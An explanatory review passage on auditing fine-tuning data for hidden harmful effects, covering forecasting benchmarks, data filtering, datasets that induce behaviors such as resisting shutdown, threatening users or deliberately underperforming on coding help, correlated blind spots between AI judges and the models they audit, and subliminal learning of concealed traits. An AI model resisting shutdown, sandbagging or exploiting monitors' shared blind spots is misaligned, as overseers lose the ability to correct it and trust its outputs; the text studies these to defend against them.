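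The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so it also depends on the probabilities themselves. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the failure emerges and 0.64 if it does not. On this test, always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, and always forecasting 22% scores about 0.17.

Each of the 17 frontier models read 100 training examples, a description of the target model, its failure rate before training and the rule for when a failure counts as emerging. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. On a version of the test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Target models that forecast their own behavior scored 0.448, below chance.

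Reading more than 100 examples did not improve the forecasts. Chen and colleagues tested two of the models with 50, 100, 200 and 350 examples, and both had their best Brier scores at 100. Part of the difficulty may be that the models had the rule but not the numerical threshold for each target. A developer would not have the threshold either, because calculating it takes six training runs on harmless data.

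The AUROC of three frontier models rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when they were given information on how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset. But this requires training the weaker models first, which is part of the work that forecasting is supposed to avoid. Fine-tuning an open model, Inkling, on the benchmark's training questions gave an AUROC of 0.682.

### A forecast from four signals

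The best forecaster in the study uses language models only to read the dataset, and leaves the final probability to a logistic regression. It combines four signals:

- **Base rate.** This is how often the failure mode emerged in the benchmark's training runs. Some failures follow many kinds of training and others are rare.
- **Coherence.** GPT-5 explores the dataset with sampling and search tools, typically reading 100 to 200 rows, and writes a report of up to 200 words on any problems and how common they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and a few rows, then scores from 0 to 100 how consistently and deliberately the data pushes towards the failure mode in question. The signal is the average of five such scores.
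- **Broad spillover.** This is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode. It is included because, as in emergent misalignment, data with one strong flaw can cause many others.
- **Susceptibility.** This is how often the target model chose the misaligned option before training.

The regression expresses each signal as a number of standard deviations above or below its average, multiplies it by a fitted weight and adds up the results. It then converts the total *s* into a probability:

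$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a dataset of flattering business advice will make a model deceptive, and compares it with a dataset of correct astronomy answers. The table applies the fitted weights to invented signal values.

| Signal | Weight | Business advice: value | Business advice: contribution | Astronomy: value | Astronomy: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
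| Base rate for deception | +0.96 | +0.5 | +0.48 | +0.5 | +0.48 |
| Coherence | −0.50 | +1.0 | −0.50 | −1.0 | +0.50 |
| Broad spillover | +2.40 | +1.2 | +2.88 | −1.2 | −2.88 |
| Susceptibility | −0.19 | −0.3 | +0.06 | −0.3 | +0.06 |
| Constant | | | −1.97 | | −1.97 |
| Total | | | 0.95 | | −3.81 |
| Forecast | | | 72% | | 2% |

Coherence has a negative weight because it is almost the same signal as broad spillover, which is the maximum of the coherence scores (their correlation is 0.97). The regression gives broad spillover a large positive weight and corrects for it with the negative weight on coherence. The negative weight therefore does not mean that data aimed at a failure makes that failure less likely. When Chen and colleagues dropped coherence and refitted the regression, the forecasts were just as accurate.

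On the main test, this forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals in its prompt, ranked the cases nearly as well (AUROC 0.785), but its probabilities were so far off that its Brier score (0.206) was worse than that of always forecasting 22%. The regression's main advantage is therefore better calibration.

### What the forecaster can tell apart

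The base rate alone has an AUROC of 0.713, higher than any frontier model achieved when asked directly. However, the base rate for a given failure mode is the same for every dataset, so a developer cannot use it to determine which of two datasets is more likely to cause deception. When the AUROC is calculated separately within each failure mode, the base rate scores exactly 0.5. Adding susceptibility raises this to 0.70, and adding the reading of the data as well raises it to 0.80.

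The forecaster predicts little about how effects differ between models, because susceptibility is the only signal that depends on the target model. Chen and colleagues describe the forecast as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model.

The 426 questions also cover only nine datasets, six of which are versions of UltraChat. The other three cover business advice, coding and health. The reported standard error is calculated as if the questions were independent, so it is probably too small. Chen and colleagues also split the models and datasets at random 200 times, and the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, which is a better guide to how the method might do on a new dataset.

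The cases most relevant to hidden subgroups are those with flawed examples mixed into real data. The smallest share of flawed examples was 10%, or 100 in 1,000. As the share of sycophantic examples in UltraChat rose from zero to 50%, the forecaster's Brier score stayed about the same. But the rate at which failures emerged rose only slightly, so the result doesn't show how well the forecaster would detect a small group.

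### Filtering UltraChat with the forecasts

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which examples to remove. A language model classifier reads each row along with the forecasts and their reasons, and drops rows that show a predicted failure. The forecaster then examines the remaining rows, and the process repeats until no failure mode looks riskier than it would with harmless data.

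The first test of the classifier used a mixture of rows with known labels. Half were harmless, a quarter were sycophantic business advice, and a quarter were coding help in which the assistant deliberately underperformed. Without the forecasts, the classifier caught 2% of the deliberate underperformance. More neutral wording in its instructions raised this to 9%, and the forecasts raised it to 21%.

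Next, Chen and colleagues filtered 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations, all of which had passed OpenAI's moderation filter for fine-tuning data. This removed 244 conversations. As a control, they removed 244 at random. The table shows how much training raised the rate of misaligned answers, in percentage points, averaged over 15 failure modes.

| Target model | No filtering | Filtered using forecasts | Same number removed at random |
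|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering lowered the increase for all three models, but random removal lowered it more for GPT-4.1. Removing a random quarter of ordinary conversations should not double a model's misalignment, as it did for Qwen3.5-4B, so that result may mostly reflect variation between training runs. The reductions for the two larger models are below half a percentage point, which Chen and colleagues elsewhere call too small to matter for behavior.

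An open-ended audit showed little benefit from filtering the data. Chen and colleagues used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one language model converses with the target and another scores how concerning the target's behavior is, from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before training, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. Each score is an average over 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns, and the difference between the last two is not statistically significant. In audits of up to ten turns, the model trained on filtered data scored slightly worse than the one trained on unfiltered data.

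Filtering helped more when there were more examples to remove. With 100 sycophantic examples among 900 UltraChat conversations, filtering reduced the increase in misaligned answers by 26% for one open model and 59% for another. Removing examples may not be enough to prevent habits that models learn from ordinary data. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed examples that showed a particular trait, such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid, from OLMo's fine-tuning data and often found very little effect on the trained model.

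### Data that looks ordinary

A careful reader can spot most of the flaws in AlignmentForecastBench's datasets. For example, GPT-5 estimated in its report on the business dataset that 98–100% of the answers were sycophantic, so the forecaster only had to judge how far the sycophancy would spread. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which the data gives little hint of its effect.

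Their collection, from the research organization Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, contains 6,575 datasets of about 150 prompts and responses. Training on each one made a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, show a target behavior more often. There are eight target behaviors:

- encouraging self-harm
- treating drunk driving as normal
- threatening the user
- resisting shutdown
- speaking as if from the nineteenth century
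- losing composure under criticism
- favoring academic careers
- siding with an alien civilization against humanity

One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

The collection can test forecasts with or without a list of possible answers. In the multiple-choice version, three GPT-5.6 models each read a whole dataset and picked one of the eight behaviors. All three missed the target behavior for 20% of the datasets. In the open version, Claude Opus 4.8 could make up to four guesses. A judge found a full match with the target behavior for only 19% of the datasets and a partial match for another 37%. The open version is closer to a real audit, since a developer has no list of candidates.

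Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, studied a dataset that raised the rate at which a model named Ronald Reagan as its favorite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o flagged anything in the dataset.

The side effects in the collection are often modest and do not always recur in repeated training runs. When Ye and colleagues retrained the small model on 540 datasets from a follow-up release, only 66% passed the release's test for their target behavior again. They also found that 72% of the original datasets induced the behavior in all five other models they tried, but only 53% did so among the datasets that all three GPT-5.6 models had missed. Some of the most "surprising" datasets may therefore be hard to predict because their effects are weak or partly due to chance.

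### Two ways to score the same answers

Ye and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 of the datasets. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol, at a higher reasoning setting than before, made three predictions for each dataset, or 192 in total. The researchers and the model chose from the same eight behaviors.

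| What counts as correct | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight behaviors that the dataset induced | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| Only the target behavior | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

The study originally counted only the target behavior as correct. Ye and colleagues then found that many datasets induce several behaviors, so a reader could name a real side effect and still be marked wrong. They trained two more models on each of the 64 datasets and accepted any behavior that appeared in both. This made about four of the eight options correct on average, so guessing scores 50%.

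GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher under the more lenient scoring mostly because it often answers "resisting shutdown". It named the target behavior in 110 of its 192 attempts. It answered "resisting shutdown" in 64 of the other 82, and the lenient scoring accepted 44 of these answers, along with 12 different ones. Without those 44, its score under the lenient scoring would be about 64% instead of 86%.

Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the model resist shutdown more often, so always predicting this effect without reading the data would have scored at least 67%, higher than the researchers did. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly chose shutdown resistance as the target behavior, it still earned credit 69% of the time, so these answers show little insight into the particular dataset.

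Ye and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the small model more willing to engage with questions about its own shutdown instead of giving a stock disclaimer. They counted a behavior as induced if it became more common after fine-tuning, without checking whether ordinary training data would have the same effect. They added this check in a follow-up release, using 40 models trained on random examples from Tülu 3's data.

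The target-only scoring is better evidence that the model detects clues in individual datasets, since always answering "resisting shutdown" would score only 12.5%. On it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45 points above chance and the researchers scored 8 points above. But the model was given all 150 examples, while the researchers saw ten at first and opened more in only 35% of trials. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes per trial, and more time might have narrowed the gap.

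The percentages also depend on which datasets were in the study. For each behavior, Ye and colleagues chose datasets by how many of the three GPT-5.6 models had identified the target, taking two each for zero, one, two, and three models. This mix is useful for comparing people with models, but it means 57% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would be right on the whole collection.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

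A frontier model barely beat chance, at best, on AlignmentForecastBench but scored 86% in the multiple-choice human study. Much of the gap comes from differences between the tasks. In AlignmentForecastBench, the forecaster has to predict whether a failure will emerge at all, and in 78% of the test cases none did. In the human study, the instructions stated that every dataset induces one of the listed behaviors, so the model only had to choose which one. A model that predicts failures too often therefore loses accuracy only on AlignmentForecastBench.

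The base rates also differ. A random answer is right half the time under the lenient scoring, so 86% is much less impressive than it would be if a random answer were right only 22% of the time.

The difficulty of forecasting also depends on the answer format. A model choosing from a list compares eight behaviors for one dataset. In AlignmentForecastBench, the model forecasts each case separately, and AUROC is calculated across different models, datasets and failure modes, so its probabilities must be consistent across all of them. Ranking failure modes within a single dataset is easier. A regression that used only the base rate and susceptibility reached an average AUROC of 0.84 on that task, and reading the data did not improve it. Knowing which failures are common was enough, as it was for a forecaster that always answered "resisting shutdown".

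The two results are therefore compatible. A language model can often pick the right behavior from a short list when it is told that one of them will occur. It is much worse at predicting whether a dataset will cause a particular problem, unless it also has records from earlier training runs.

### From a thousand rows to millions

In both studies the datasets are tiny compared with real post-training data. GPT-5 sampled 100 to 200 rows of 1,000, and the models in the side-effects study read all 150. The Olmo 3 recipe uses 2.1 million demonstrations. If a group makes up a share *q* of a large dataset, a random sample of *n* rows misses it completely with probability

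$$(1-q)^n$$

For a group that makes up 0.1% of the rows and a sample of 200, this is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

| Group's share of the data | Rows in a dataset of 2.1 million | Chance that 200 random rows include none | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 210,000 | almost zero | about 30 |
| 1% | 21,000 | 13% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,100 | 82% | about 3,000 |
| 0.02% | 420 | 96% | about 15,000 |

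The share in the last row is close to that of the identity prompts that made Tülu 3 say the Allen Institute had created other companies' models. A group of 150 rows, the size of a dataset in the side-effects collection, would make up 0.007% of a dataset of 2.1 million. Neither study tested whether its side effects still occur at such a small share.

One row rarely reveals a pattern. An auditor would need to sample about 6,300 rows to have a 95% chance of including at least three from a group that makes up 0.1% of the dataset. GPT-5 could quickly find the rest of a group with its search tools, but only after it had some indication of what to search for.

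An auditor is more likely to find a small subgroup by sampling each source separately. Tülu 3's 250 or so corrections of false claims about inventions are in a source of about 11,000 prompts. A random sample of 200 from the full 940,000 would miss all of them about 95% of the time, while 200 from that source alone would miss them about 1% of the time and include four or five on average. The auditor would then see a few accurate corrections, and would still have to guess that they teach a model to deny true claims.

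## When the auditor has the same blind spots as the model

An auditor can read the right examples and still miss what is wrong with them. It may be unable to represent the feature they share. For example, an image network may give nearly the same embedding to a dog facing left and a dog facing right. The auditor may also represent the feature but treat it as normal, so a model that flatters users might not flag flattering answers. Or it may detect something odd, such as outdated bird names, but not predict that it will affect training. Any of these failures is a shared blind spot if the feature affects the target model.

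### Features missing from the representation

Domino clusters images by their CLIP embeddings, so it has trouble separating images that CLIP places together. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found such images by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. Two images form a "CLIP-blind pair" if the cosine similarity of their embeddings (1 means the same direction) is above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. The researchers looked for visual details that CLIP missed in 150 pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about them, such as which way a dog is facing.

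"Eyes Wide Shut? Exploring the Visual Shortcomings of Multimodal LLMs" tested multimodal language models with questions about pairs of images that CLIP encodes as similar despite clear visual differences. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models earned credit for a pair only if they answered both of its questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%, and only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher than that. These models are long out of date, but the test also showed how a weakness can pass from one model to another. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP both take their visual input from CLIP, and their scores on nine kinds of visual detail had a correlation of more than 0.7 with CLIP's. An auditor built on CLIP would tend to overlook the same details.

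Making CLIP-style networks larger helped with only two of the nine kinds of visual detail, color and the state of an object. On orientation, the best of ten networks matched 4 of 15 pairs correctly. Adding a different network, such as DINOv2, helps more, but it can reveal only the details it represents. DINOv2 also has weaknesses, since a multimodal model became worse at following instructions as the researchers replaced more of its CLIP features with DINOv2 features.

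*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* argues that training teaches networks to ignore differences in how a hospital took or processed an X-ray, which hides the resulting failures from methods that cluster embeddings. A classifier's own features can't completely hide a difference that causes failures, because, as Sohoni and colleagues pointed out, a gap in accuracy means that the features differ. But the signal may be too faint to form a cluster beside much larger differences in anatomy and disease. And if the embeddings come from a separate network, that network may discard a difference that affects the target model.

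The study therefore groups X-rays by spatial frequency. Low frequencies correspond to broad light and dark areas, and high frequencies to fine detail and noise. For each image, the method averages the strength of each frequency over all directions to get a curve, then clusters images with similarly shaped curves. The researchers trained classifiers on CheXpert and tested them on three other X-ray collections.

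In one collection, the AUC for detecting fluid around the lungs was 0.645 in the worst group, compared with 0.824 to 0.863 in groups defined by age, sex or the direction of the X-ray. However, the study's "outliers" in that collection, a set made by merging every cluster of fewer than ten images, also had an AUC of 0.645. The images in the worst group may therefore have little in common except being unusual.

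The study compared its frequency outliers with outliers selected by their distance from other images in a network's feature space. Across nine combinations of disease and image collection, the AUC was below average for the frequency outliers in seven and for the feature-space outliers in five. This is modest evidence that selecting images by frequency can find failures that selecting them by network features misses. The feature-space method was the closest comparison to a slice discovery method such as Domino, which the study did not test.

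### Flaws that look normal to a similar model

A language model may miss an error in an answer because it would have given the same answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions without showing the judges the correct answers. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model by how much the two models' answers overlapped beyond what their accuracy alone would produce.

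Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge resembles other good models, which deserve high scores. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and Llama scored 51%.

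In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. Among 71 models on a test with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a second test, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging will mark the wrong answer as correct.

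Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when the models come from different developers. Errors in the answer keys could explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake, and this would happen most often with accurate models. The tests used exam questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models judge training data.

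The same problem can affect a benchmark for auditors. To build AlignmentForecastBench, Chen and colleagues ran each candidate question ten times on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They discarded a question if any of the three models chose the misaligned option more than 20% of the time, reasoning that the question was probably ambiguous. This is a sensible way to remove bad questions, but it also removes good questions about any misaligned behavior that one of these models has.

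Developers often use one of their own models as a judge. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 screen the training transcripts of its successor, Opus 4.8, and score some of the newer model's behavior. The company acknowledged that the scores may reflect Opus 4.7's biases. Anthropic also tested whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, but a judge can pass that test and still overlook a flaw it shares with its successor.

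### How much a second auditor helps

A developer might use two auditors in the hope that each will catch what the other misses. Suppose each misses a share *m* of the problems, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If each auditor misses 20% of the problems and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, so when the first auditor misses a problem, the second also misses it 60% of the time.

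The benefit of adding more auditors depends on why their misses are correlated. Some problems may be invisible to every auditor, while each auditor misses the rest independently. In that case, if each auditor misses 20% of problems overall, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that about 11.1% of problems are invisible to all auditors and that each auditor misses 10% of the others.

| Number of auditors | Missed by all, independent auditors | Missed by all, some problems invisible |
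|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 10 | almost zero | 11.1% |

A second auditor with different weaknesses from the first can be more useful than a more accurate one with the same weaknesses. If the first auditor misses 20% of problems and the second independently misses 30%, both miss only 6%.

Kim and colleagues' figure of 60% is not an estimate of ρ, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both are wrong. Error consistency, an older measure that Goel and colleagues adapted, is closer to what a developer needs:

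$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of cases in which both auditors are right or both are wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected if they were independent. Two independent auditors that each catch 80% of problems would agree in 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of cases. If they instead both miss 12% of problems, they both catch 72% and agree in 84% of cases. Error consistency is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, the same as ρ. A developer can estimate error consistency by giving both auditors the same set of planted problems.

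Choosing an auditor from another developer probably lowers the correlation, but how much is uncertain. On the four-option test, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than equally accurate models from different companies. On the other test, the difference was about 7 points, and a shared architecture added another 8. Accuracy mattered more on the four-option test, where agreement was about 14 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

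### Effects that the auditor does not expect

An auditor may describe a dataset correctly and still fail to predict what a model will learn from it. In AlignmentForecastBench, the target models did slightly worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.448) at forecasting how training would affect their own behavior.

This is weak evidence that the models are systematically wrong about themselves. With 95 positive cases among 426, random forecasts would score between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of tests, even if the cases were independent. Chen and colleagues also caution that the target models were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may be bad at forecasting in general. Comparing each model's forecasts about itself with those of an equally capable model would test for self-knowledge. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't get a useful forecast just by asking the target model.

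### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model learns something from training data that contains no visible sign of it. In the standard experiment, as explained in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any response that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction. The student becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favorite animal.

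As Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) propose a general explanation that does not depend on a shared origin. They start from evidence that a simple product of two vectors approximates the log-probability a model gives to response *r*, given prompt *p* and system prompt *s* (a standing instruction such as "you love cats"):

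$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] \approx \langle \psi(p,r),\, \phi(s) \rangle$$

The vector φ(*s*) represents the instruction, and ψ(*p*,*r*) represents the prompt and response. The brackets mean that one multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Writing φ(∅) for the case with no instruction, the instruction changes the log-probability of the response by about

$$\langle \psi(p,r),\, \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing) \rangle$$

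If this value is positive, the instruction makes the response more likely. Responses from a teacher that loves cats will usually have a small positive value, even if they contain only numbers. In lecture notes with the same title, Syla and Li (2026) explain that fine-tuning shifts the model's default state, φ(∅), in a direction influenced by the sum of the example vectors. If that sum points partly towards "you love cats", the student starts to behave as if someone had given it the instruction.

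Suppose each of 10,000 examples pushes the model by 0.01 towards loving cats, and by 1, forwards or backwards at random, along an unrelated dimension. The pushes towards cats add up to 100. The random pushes mostly cancel out, and typically also total about 100. In a single example, the push towards cats is a hundredth of the size of the random push, and in a batch of 100 examples its total is still only about a tenth of the random total. An auditor who reads a few examples at a time has almost no chance of noticing it.

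The explanation implies that ordinary data could have such effects too. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali and colleagues took an existing preference dataset and kept the pairs for which a chosen instruction most increased a model's preference for the preferred response. They then removed examples directly related to the instruction and trained other models on the rest. One model began answering in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. They report that the effects persisted across models with different architectures, so an auditor cannot rule them out just because the data came from an unrelated model.

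A dataset like this may contain no subgroup for an auditor to describe. Slice discovery methods and text comparisons look for a concept that the members of a group share, but these examples share only a slight statistical tendency. Some planted effects also survive data filtering. However, because researchers planted these effects deliberately, the datasets do not show how often such effects arise by accident.

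### Using the target model as a measuring instrument

What a dataset teaches depends on how the target model represents it, which is an argument for using the same model, or a similar one, as the auditor. Methods that predict side effects from the target's internal features already rely on this idea. Hu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for it. Instead of asking a model to forecast what it will learn, they look for the system prompt that makes the training data most probable:

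$$\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x, s)\big]$$

Here *D* is the dataset and θ₀ is the model before fine-tuning. They proved that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, no prompt fits better than the one the teacher received. Finding that prompt is difficult because there are so many possible texts. Their method, SALVE, works in three steps:

1. Replace the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tune them until the model fits the data as well as possible. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
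2. Ask the same model to state its system prompt in words.
3. Build up the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best fit the data.

SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. GPT-5.4-mini named it in none, even though it was given examples from the data and could use the scores of its proposals to improve them over many rounds.

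SALVE could also use the target model's gradients, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of having a similar auditor. But gradients alone were not enough. Six other methods used them without asking the model to put the result into words, and none named the animal in any run. An earlier method that did ask the model succeeded in 17 of 20 runs.

An auditor can therefore sometimes describe what a dataset teaches even if its examples have no visible feature in common. SALVE also worked on ordinary preference data. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to search 740,000 pairs and select 25,000 that would encourage flattery or malice. They then ran SALVE on the selected pairs with that model and four unrelated ones. A language model read each recovered prompt and guessed how training on the pairs would change behavior. For almost every model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt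 that revealed the trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost always produced generic prompts.

The recovered prompts can also contain invented details. One prompt about flattery also described the model as "very judgmental about carbs". Hu and colleagues warn that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effects, so it could easily miss a small subgroup. They suggest dividing the data into parts and finding a prompt for each.

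These results are compatible with the target models' poor forecasts about themselves. A model's response to the data can be informative even if the model can't predict how training will change it. A developer could process the data with the target model and have a different model, or a person, interpret the results.

### Planted problems, human review and retraining

Planted problems let a developer measure an auditor's blind spots, but mostly the ones that somebody has thought of. Ye and colleagues partly avoided this limit for a few of their datasets. They took 50,000 demonstrations from Tülu 3's data, after removing any that contained forbidden keywords. They scored each demonstration by how much an instruction to show the target behavior raised the probability of its response, and kept the top 150. Someone still had to choose the behavior, but didn't have to work out which examples would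 teach it. The method produced only one candidate dataset per behavior, so at most eight of the 6,575 datasets in their collection came from it.

Human review helps most when the auditor cannot represent a feature that people see easily, such as the direction a dog is facing. It helps much less when the difficulty is predicting how data will affect a model. The machine-learning researchers in Ye and colleagues' study did this only slightly better than guessing, and people have even fewer clues when the data consists of random numbers.

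Retraining the model does not require anyone to spot the problem in the data, but someone still has to choose which behaviors to test and under what conditions. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, using its default system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. In their most successful run with that prompt, the model named wolves in 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before training. Without a system prompt, the same model named them in only 12.9%. A developer who tested it only without the prompt could easily have concluded that the data had little effect.

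Whether subliminal learning occurs also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect was weak or absent when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Later experiments produced it when all the weights were trained, but they needed better-chosen learning rates and up to a million examples. A quick LoRA run on a sample of the data may therefore have a different result from the full training run.

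Hu and colleagues found a similar problem with two Llama models. Standard fine-tuning on the number sequences barely changed the models' favorite animals, although SALVE could recover the trait from the same data. The trait appeared when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the system prompt during training and testing, or when they trained only the part of the model that converts tokens into vectors. So one retraining run with no side effects doesn't show that a dataset is harmless.
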